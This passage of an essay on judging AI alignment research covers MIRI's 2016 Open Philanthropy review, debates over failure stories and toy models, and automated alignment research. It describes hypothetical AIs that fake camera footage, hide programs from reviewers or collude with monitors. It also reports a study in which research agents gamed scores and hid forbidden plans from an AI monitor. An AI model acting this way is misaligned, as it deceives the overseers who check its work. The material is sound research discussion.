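MIRI chose the results for review, but Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff. Their work would show what an additional researcher might contribute, and choosing it avoided older papers that Christiano might have worked on.

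The outside reviewers had to say whether each paper was new and correct, how long someone else would need to get similar results, and how much it improved understanding of reasoning with limited computation. The advisers also had to judge whether the paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI and how promising it was compared with other approaches.

### What the reviewers concluded

The HOL paper received the most favorable reviews. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the paper's outside reviewer called it an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer's main reservation was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on any self-updating program. One adviser considered the paper the most impressive MIRI work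 they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual for AI safety. This adviser expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped, and therefore thought that problems with proving theorems about theorem-provers would probably not arise.

Reviewers were less enthusiastic about *Inductive Coherence*. Its algorithm produces a series of estimates for each statement, and the time needed for the *n*th estimate grows doubly exponentially with *n*. If the *n*th estimate took 2^(2ⁿ) steps, the tenth would take about 10³⁰⁸. One outside reviewer also suspected that there was no general way to tell how close an early estimate was to the final one. An adviser pointed out that the guarantee covers only what happens eventually. A system could satisfy it while being certain of something false today, as long as more computing time would correct the mistake.

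The paper on delays fared worst. If the *n*th result arrives after eⁿ steps, a learner has seen only 13 results after a million steps, so it can't reliably work out which of several forecasters to trust. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that one forecaster is already as good as possible, and its algorithm eventually does as well as that one. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write out a correct argument, and found gaps in the published proof. These estimates differ so much that asking how long the work would take seems an unreliable way to judge it.

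The advisers compared the combined results to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They generally didn't think solving MIRI's research problems was crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

### Why MIRI still got $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It instead recommended $500,000, despite "strong reservations" about the research.

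Open Philanthropy's staff did not fully trust their own verdict, because few people were qualified to judge the work and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. They also had reasons to fund MIRI that had little to do with the five results. MIRI was unlikely to attract much money from traditional sources. It had drawn attention to the alignment problem when hardly anyone else was discussing it, and in May 2016 it had announced a second agenda, closer to machine learning, that might turn out better. Part of the grant was compensation for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy thought one could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, so the size of the grant is a poor guide to what it thought of the papers.

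### Soares's predictions and reply

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, had sent Open Philanthropy his predictions before the reviews began. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, published them with his reply. The table compares them with the outside reviews that Open Philanthropy released:

| Paper | Predicted "bad" | Predicted "meh" | Predicted "good" | Outside reviews |
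|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | One, favourable |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two, unenthusiastic |
| Delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two, critical |

Soares was broadly right about two papers and underestimated the third. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. When one reviewer did, Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor posted a clarification.

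MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer conversations, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, poor reviews are weak evidence that the work was bad. For example, if reviewers were unimpressed by 80% of good work in this area and 90% of bad work, a poor review would lower the probability that the work was good only from 50% to 47%. But the favourable review of the HOL paper suggests that an outsider could recognise good work of this kind without being persuaded by MIRI first.

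Soares agreed with several criticisms and said that neither of the other two papers was very compelling alone, but he cared about how they were related. *Inductive Coherence* respects logical connections, so the probabilities of claims known to exclude each other add up to at most 1. The method for delays picks up observed patterns, such as the digits of π occurring about equally often. MIRI found that the simplest ways of doing these two things were incompatible, and its attempts to do both led to logical induction. This connection is a good reason to value the two papers together, but reviewers who each assessed only one could hardly have given credit for it.

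He also said that MIRI worked on logic because it was the best available tool for describing claims such as "this program outputs 7", though MIRI didn't expect advanced AI to be built from theorem-provers. He thought he and the advisers really disagreed about how hard it would be to make a very capable AI safe without understanding its reasoning in principle, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

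Soares included as an appendix some comments that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote before the reviews, and these bear more directly on toy designs. Yudkowsky says that Armstrong's utility indifference "completely failed to work" but was still progress, because it turned a vague worry about off-switches into a problem people could work on. He expected the techniques that eventually worked to have simple cores that a reviewer would think obvious. Judging such a design by how long a graduate student would need to reproduce it would therefore undervalue it. A student could reproduce the formula for utility indifference in minutes, but would take much longer to notice that somebody should write one.

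### Dewey's estimate of 10%

Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, explained the doubts about relevance more fully. He began with the best case he could make for the research, which was that advanced AI will have a huge impact and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason, he argued, designers will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so developing that account first would be safest.

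Dewey accepted much of this, including MIRI's complaints about AIXI, but he gave only about a 25% chance that the research would apply to early advanced AI. He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone fix or design a real system. AIXI was the obvious candidate, but two accomplished researchers had told him only that it inspired them. The axioms might also take too many resources to approximate, or describe a neural network in terms that didn't help anyone understand how it might fail.

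Dewey was also troubled that so few AI researchers supported the work. Social barriers might explain this, since MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unusual style. For example, he thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance that most philosophers had overlooked. But the reviewers had described the papers accurately, and AI researchers had taken up other MIRI topics, particularly corrigibility, which the advisers consistently found more promising. The unfavourable review therefore doesn't extend to the shutdown designs, and Dewey's comparison is evidence in their favour.

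Taking both doubts into account, he estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help, assuming little other alignment research. He was about 75% confident that it was more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. This approach suited existing methods, and the AI would not need a perfect model of people to learn that they don't want to be killed. After allowing for such alternatives, he lowered his 20% estimate to about 10%.

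If MIRI's research mattered only when the alternative failed, and the two were independent, the 20% would have fallen to 5%. Dewey's higher figure makes sense because he thought serious problems with learning from people would make MIRI's approach more likely to be needed. He also gave weight to the fact that MIRI's researchers, whose judgement he respected, were much more optimistic than he was. He thought it would be a mistake to give their views only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his. He favoured funding enough of the work to find out whether he was wrong, and considered MIRI's existing size about right for that.

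### Replies to Dewey

Soares replied in the comments that he did not expect most mistakes to cause a catastrophe. He thought that more often the AI would not work, or its developers would see it was misaligned and not know how to fix it. He worried about early choices that are hard to undo, and compared them to the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a decision from the early 1970s that still causes security flaws.

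Another commenter questioned whether the theory had to describe a whole AI. Programmers use temporal logic to state requirements for sharing data safely between processes, such as "a process that asks for access eventually gets it". The logic doesn't cover memory use or the user interface, but it prevents one kind of error. This weakens Dewey's argument, which relied on the lack of complete descriptions, although MIRI would still have needed to show that its own theory had a comparable use.

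Wei Dai, who had worked on related problems, thought Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. Dai estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise in code, and that many of their problems would also arise for MIRI. Dewey agreed that Dai's point had some merit, but still found the arguments for Christiano's approach easier to follow. According to another comment, all four advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. This is a fair concern about the panel, though Christiano had started out working on MIRI's approach and moved away from it.

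One reader put the chance above 10% but thought Dewey's conclusion would be wrong even at 10%. The reader argued that everyone available should work on a line of research with a 10% chance of being decisive for human survival. Dewey's figure was for the chance of helping significantly, which is a weaker claim, but he didn't explain why it justified roughly MIRI's current size and not twice that.

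The debate settled little, and three years later *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* observed that it was unclear what the two sides disagreed about. It set out several possible arguments for the research, with objections to each.

### Later funding and MIRI's change of direction

Open Philanthropy changed its decision within about a year. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* recommends $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier annual rate. The main new evidence was that a machine-learning researcher, whom others in the field considered outstanding, had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had since funded other groups. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) also emphasises the logical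 induction paper.

In 2016, outside reviewers hadn't been able to read the result that later changed the funder's mind. Its reception supports Soares's claim that the two weaker papers were steps towards something better. But that reception was one enthusiastic review, and Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research after weighing its advisers' opinions. It had, however, become more convinced that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

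Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.65 million for MIRI in 2019, on the advice of a separate committee, and saw the pros and cons much as before. It recommended a further $7.7 million in 2020. The four grants total about $14.6 million, but they don't show whether the 2016 verdict was right, because Open Philanthropy supported MIRI partly for reasons unrelated to that question.

Dewey's preference for learning from people looks like a good forecast of what developers would use, since they now train language models on human demonstrations and ratings. People disagree about whether it was the safer choice. The 2026 retrospective *What just happened?* argues that "pragmatic" alignment research of this general kind helped the three leading AI companies advance capabilities in the name of safety. Neither the 2016 review nor Dewey's estimate accounted for that risk.

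MIRI moved away from the reviewed agenda. In 2018 it announced new research directions that it would keep mostly private, and in 2020 it reported that its leaders no longer had enough hope in them to make them the main focus. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, saying that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. That reason is about the time available, which makes it closer to the advisers' point that this kind of theory would probably be of little use if deep learning led to advanced AI first. It doesn't show that the reviewers were right about the quality of the papers.

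## Competing standards for judging a design

Open Philanthropy's reviewers could judge whether a proof was correct, but they had no agreed way to tell whether theory about agents would make AI safer. Paul Christiano, one of the advisers, later described his test in *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021). He looks for a way of training AI that avoids "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. A proposal passes only if nobody can tell a plausible story in which it produces such an AI.

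### Searching for a failure story

Christiano alternates between proposing a training method and looking for a way it could fail. A failure counts against the method even if it is unlikely. He also rejects a method if it would leave an AI unable to compete with AIs trained in other ways.

One of Christiano's examples starts with an AI that predicts what its cameras would record after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. It might find a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows people pleasant but false footage. Christiano next proposes giving the raters AI assistants to point out what they missed. But the AI might have information that the assistants can't extract, such as what code is running on a computer out of view. He then considers searching for a model of the world that people can understand and that still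 predicts the videos. The search might produce a model that describes only atoms, and people couldn't tell from it whether anyone had hacked the cameras.

The story about atoms turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer. Christiano fixed it by replacing atoms with other concepts that people would find unfamiliar, and concluded that the method still needed work.

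He thinks this process can be quicker than experiments, because it's often easier to imagine one failure than to predict how a trained AI will behave in practice. It also doesn't require knowing what future AI will look like. He guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story. If the search failed, he expected it to turn up simple situations where misalignment seems inevitable, which would also be worth knowing.

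Few toy designs would meet this standard. The quantilizer has a failure story in which the AI hides a program in its share trades, and low-impact agents have one in which the agent builds its own backup.

The main difficulty is deciding which failure stories count as plausible. One commenter described a story that seems to fit any method, in which the designers overlook some situation, what the AI has learned doesn't work there, and the AI does something terrible. Christiano replied that he starts with stories like that and adds detail, such as what exactly the AI learned and why that would lead it to kill people. He stops when he finds a contradiction or feels sure that somebody could fill in the rest. He admitted that this takes discretion, and the commenter liked the method but did not expect to be able to apply it. Two careful people could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same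 design. Christiano's best reply is that cryptography also began with informal stories about how somebody might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at exact definitions.

Another commenter arranged possible standards from the most lenient to the strictest:

| Standard | Accept a design when |
|---|---|
| Naive | somebody can explain how it would work |
| Typical case | people have looked hard for failures, and failure doesn't seem the likeliest outcome |
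| Worst case | people have looked hard and found no plausible failure |
| Ordinary paranoia | people have looked hard and found no physically possible failure |
| Security mindset | somebody has also argued from concrete, very likely premises that it won't fail |

The commenter expected many AI companies to settle for the naive standard, and thought MIRI favoured the security mindset. Christiano saw no sharp line between the worst case and ordinary paranoia, because the remaining failure stories should become less and less plausible as a method improves. He considered the security mindset a more distant goal and expected experiments to replace theory on the way to it. Even for a method that looked good on paper, he thought practical work would eventually exceed theoretical work many times over.

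Many people told Christiano that his estimate was far too optimistic. He answered that theorists often either solve a problem or learn why they can't, and that egregious misalignment feels avoidable. He compared it to a program that starts recording your keystrokes when you unzip a malicious file, which careful programmers should be able to prevent. When another commenter compared the problem to building a bridge that doesn't collapse, a critic replied that nobody could yet sketch the AI equivalent of a bridge that would stay up. Christiano wrote that it would be crazy to be confident on the basis of such intuitions. His estimate is a reason to try the method, but only weak evidence about whether it will work.

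### Removing confusion

Yudkowsky judges a design by whether it makes a confusing problem clearer. *Unbounded analysis* asks whether you could now write the program if you had an unlimited computer to run it on. It imagines a philosopher whose theory of chess refers to the "ideal goodness" of each move and gives it a symbol. A programmer using the theory can write the code that displays the board, but gets stuck on the function that should calculate ideal goodness. Yudkowsky thinks people can learn to notice such gaps without writing any code.

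A related mistake is to hide the difficulty in an extra term. AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment, so it can't reason properly about dropping an anvil on its own head. If somebody adds a term for the expected utility of everything that damages or alters the agent, but nobody can say how to calculate that term, the formula is no longer a solution. Yudkowsky considers it a warning sign when a paper is very easy to write.

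The quantilizer does well on this test because it can work with a flawed utility function and take its base distribution from human behaviour. The satisficer that tries its options in order of effort and harm does badly, because its measure of effort and harm is a placeholder for something nobody knows how to calculate.

A design can pass this test and still be irrelevant. *Unbounded analysis* concedes that results about idealised agents may not apply to realistic ones. Rice and Manheim (2022) call MIRI's research of this kind one of the most controversial approaches to AI safety.

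In *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), Alex Altair explains why he runs no experiments in his work on the theory of agents. Scientists usually look for a theory that explains their observations, while mathematicians can prove theorems that correspond to nothing in the world. Altair wants to understand something real, powerful agents, but almost entirely through mathematics. Those agents don't exist yet, and building one to study it would be too dangerous. He thinks that existing AI models don't behave in the way he wants to understand, and that a lifetime among people has given him enough information about agents, but he lacks the right concepts. He compares his work to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, which he doubts required any experiments, and notes that researchers worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

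One reader commented that most elegant mathematics never has a practical use, and that people remember the exceptions because they are good stories. The reader suggested that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. Humans and language models are both partly agents, the reader argued, so a theory of agents should help explain them. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust its account of the first dangerous AI. The reader also thought Altair lacked important data on how well the word "agent" describes the systems people will actually build.

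Another commenter defended Altair by listing ideas that began as pure thought, including Einstein's work on simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that genes were irregular crystals. The commenter added that most experiments come to nothing too. The critic replied that experiments are supposed to work this way, because they show scientists which theories to drop, and that someone who can't imagine a relevant experiment has no way of learning that a theory doesn't apply.

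Turner's theorems on power-seeking support both sides. Anyone can check the proofs without an experiment, and they still hold. But Turner later decided that his work had misunderstood what reward does in a trained network, and nobody could have discovered that by checking the proofs. Altair's method is good at showing what follows from a definition of an agent, but much weaker at showing whether a trained AI fits the definition.

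### Results in trained systems

Some researchers count a design as useful only once it predicts or changes what trained systems do. On this view, the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real machine-learning models. Early arguments about dangerous AI relied on analogies with evolution and on agents with unlimited computing power, whereas neural networks have limited computing power and researchers can inspect and alter their internals. One critic complained that since 2014 theorists had been developing mathematics meant to apply to any agent, but had hardly tried it on language models, which can at least imitate agents.

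In 2024 John Wentworth, a theoretical alignment researcher, made the opposite charge, that the field had drifted towards certain problems because they were easy. One of his examples of a hard problem was the worst-case version of finding out what an AI knows when its cameras may be misleading. A critic replied that this problem isn't based on any AI that could plausibly exist, and that turning to experiments was a sensible response to the success of neural networks.

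Christiano had already answered a similar complaint about his simplified AIs. A real network will be much messier than one that simulates physics or follows logical rules, but he doubted that a safety method that fails on simple reasoning would work on complicated reasoning. His argument seems right for methods meant to work on any AI, but it is less persuasive against a method designed for a particular kind of network, which might never reason in the way that would make the method fail.

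The experiments on toy designs give Wentworth's charge some support, because in each case the researchers measured what they could. Thornley and colleagues did not test resistance to shutdown, and the MONA experiments did not settle whether an agent had developed goals of its own.

But experiments also produced results that nobody had reached by argument. In SafeLife, extra auxiliary rewards did not help, and Carey's quantilizers had mixed results against plain imitation. A theorist working only from the definitions would probably have expected otherwise.

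### Partial protection

A design that fails Christiano's test might still be useful as one safeguard among several, as Thornley intended his shutdown proposal to be. How useful it is depends on whether the safeguards miss the same dangerous actions. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, one in a thousand gets past all three when the misses are independent, but one in ten does when all three miss the same actions.

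A capable AI makes the second case more likely, because a search for high-scoring actions may favour the ones that every safeguard misses. Safeguards that are themselves AIs might also cooperate with the system they are supposed to watch, as FairBots would.

Quantilizers provide a partial answer. Suppose a person would do something disastrous once in 10,000 decisions, and a reviewer would catch 90% of these disasters. The reviewer would then miss one disaster in every 100,000 decisions. By Taylor's bound, a 0.1-quantilizer based on that person is at most ten times as likely as the person to cause any kind of harm, including harm that a reviewer misses. It would therefore get a disaster past the reviewer at most once in 10,000 decisions, even if its score and the reviewer had exactly the same blind spots, whereas a maximiser might do so every time. The quantilizer isn't safe enough to use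 alone, but it lets designers rely on a reviewer they have tested only on ordinary human decisions.

Almost any design can count as partial protection, so calling it that means little without saying how much harm it prevents and what drawbacks it has. In Overman and Bayati's software test, for example, the overseers did barely better than a random choice with the same level of sabotage.

Some supporters of theoretical research accept partial protection as a stopgap. They think imperfect training methods, human oversight and regulation might together control roughly human-level AI for a decade or two, but not far more capable AI. If so, a flawed design could still give people time to find a better one.

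### What a toy model can explain

Philosophers of science have asked how a model known to be false can explain anything. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) answer that it depends on whether the model is based on a well-confirmed theory. For example, physicists can calculate the Earth's orbit as if the solar system contained only the Sun and the Earth. This assumption is false, but they can correct the error by using Newton's laws to add the other planets. The simple model therefore helps explain how the Earth actually moves.

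Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation has no such theory behind it. It places two groups of agents at random on a grid, and an agent moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours belong to its own group. Segregated areas soon form, even though every agent would be content in a mixed one. The model leaves out income and much else, so it can't explain why Chicago is segregated, but it shows how segregation could arise without strong prejudice. That is enough to refute the claim that only racism can cause it. Reutlinger and colleagues call this "how-possibly understanding". They add that such models can inspire more accurate ones and help students grasp an idea quickly.

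Making a model more realistic can also make it harder to understand. A sociologist's simulation of unemployment in Stockholm had 87,924 agents, with characteristics taken from real demographic data. Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that anyone could grasp how it works the way they can grasp Schelling's model.

Toy agent designs are like Schelling's model, because no well-confirmed theory describes how advanced AI will choose its actions. FairBot shows that two different programs could cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Sally's game show illustrates how a satisficer could have a reason to become a maximiser. We can't infer from either example what a trained AI will do.

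In *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, Sjölin Wirling doubts that toy models always show even that something is possible. They are commonly thought to do so if their imaginary worlds are credible, like the world of a good novel. But the world of Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for crimes they haven't yet committed, is coherent even if nobody could ever foresee the future. Readers need some background knowledge to tell which credible worlds are possible, and it is unclear what that knowledge would be in a field without a theory.

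Christiano's AI that simulates every atom is a good example of the problem, because it seemed possible until he checked it against a fact about computers. The objection is weaker against FairBot, because a theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate. It matters most for stories about what a neural network might learn.

*Talk about toy models* (Luczak, 2017) argues that a toy model can serve an important purpose without representing anything. The agent in *Corrigibility* may be an example. Researchers learned from it that five reasonable requirements for a shutdown button are hard to meet together, and that lesson doesn't depend on whether any real AI resembles the agent.

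### When AI writes the proposals

Applying any of these standards takes people time, and AI can now produce proposals far faster than people can judge them. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that how much this matters depends on how people can check the work. Some research aims to raise a number, such as a score on a test of honesty. Much of the rest is like ordinary science, where experiments help people decide between explanations. But in what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, people can only think and argue about a claim. He puts theories of agency in this category, along with safety proposals that nobody can test yet. People have a poor record of settling such questions, as the long disagreements in philosophy show.

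Toy designs with theorems are partly an exception, because a proof assistant can check AI-written proofs, as Lean did for Duclaux and colleagues. But checking a proof doesn't show whether programs that read each other's source code are a good model of future AI.

Carlsmith points out that people also judge research by who produced it. Readers can usually assume that a colleague's design is an honest attempt to solve the problem, but an AI may have learned to write whatever its reviewers tend to like. He suggests automating experimental research first and using it to improve methods for checking conceptual work, for example by testing whether AI assistance helps people reach correct judgements. He acknowledges that such tests are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where people rarely know the right answer.

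Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic, tested research of the kind that aims to raise a number. They chose ten common failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, and selected several public tests for each. Teams of five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 then looked for ways to train small language models out of each failure:

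1. Other agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Each of the five read the survey and the team's results so far, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it.
3. An AI monitor checked the code against the rules, which banned using test data or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it.
5. The team repeated this for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

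The best methods closed from 26% (flattery) to 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. They also improved results on a test that was new to the agents.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea for each of the seven failures. At about $4 an hour per agent, running a team for that long cost roughly $130, not counting the cost of training. A human idea that took eight hours cost up to $1,200. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

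Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods differed only by random error, the top one would typically score about 2.6 standard deviations better than its true performance. The good results on the unseen test are therefore more convincing than the scores the agents were trying to raise.

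The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Usually they resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to hide a forbidden plan from the monitor. They also tended to stay close to published work. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach from a 2023 paper.

These are strong results for problems that researchers can already measure, but researchers have no comparable way to test a new toy design. Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to open-ended research, where the people judging an AI's work can miss its mistakes.

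A large supply of proposals could make acceptance by reviewers a less reliable sign that a design is good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers accept 80% of good designs and 5% of bad ones. If one design in a hundred is good, about 14% of the designs they accept are good. If AI makes designs so easy to produce that only one in a thousand is good, that share falls to about 1.6%. To get it back to 14%, reviewers would have to accept only 0.5% of bad designs instead of 5%, while reading many more of them.
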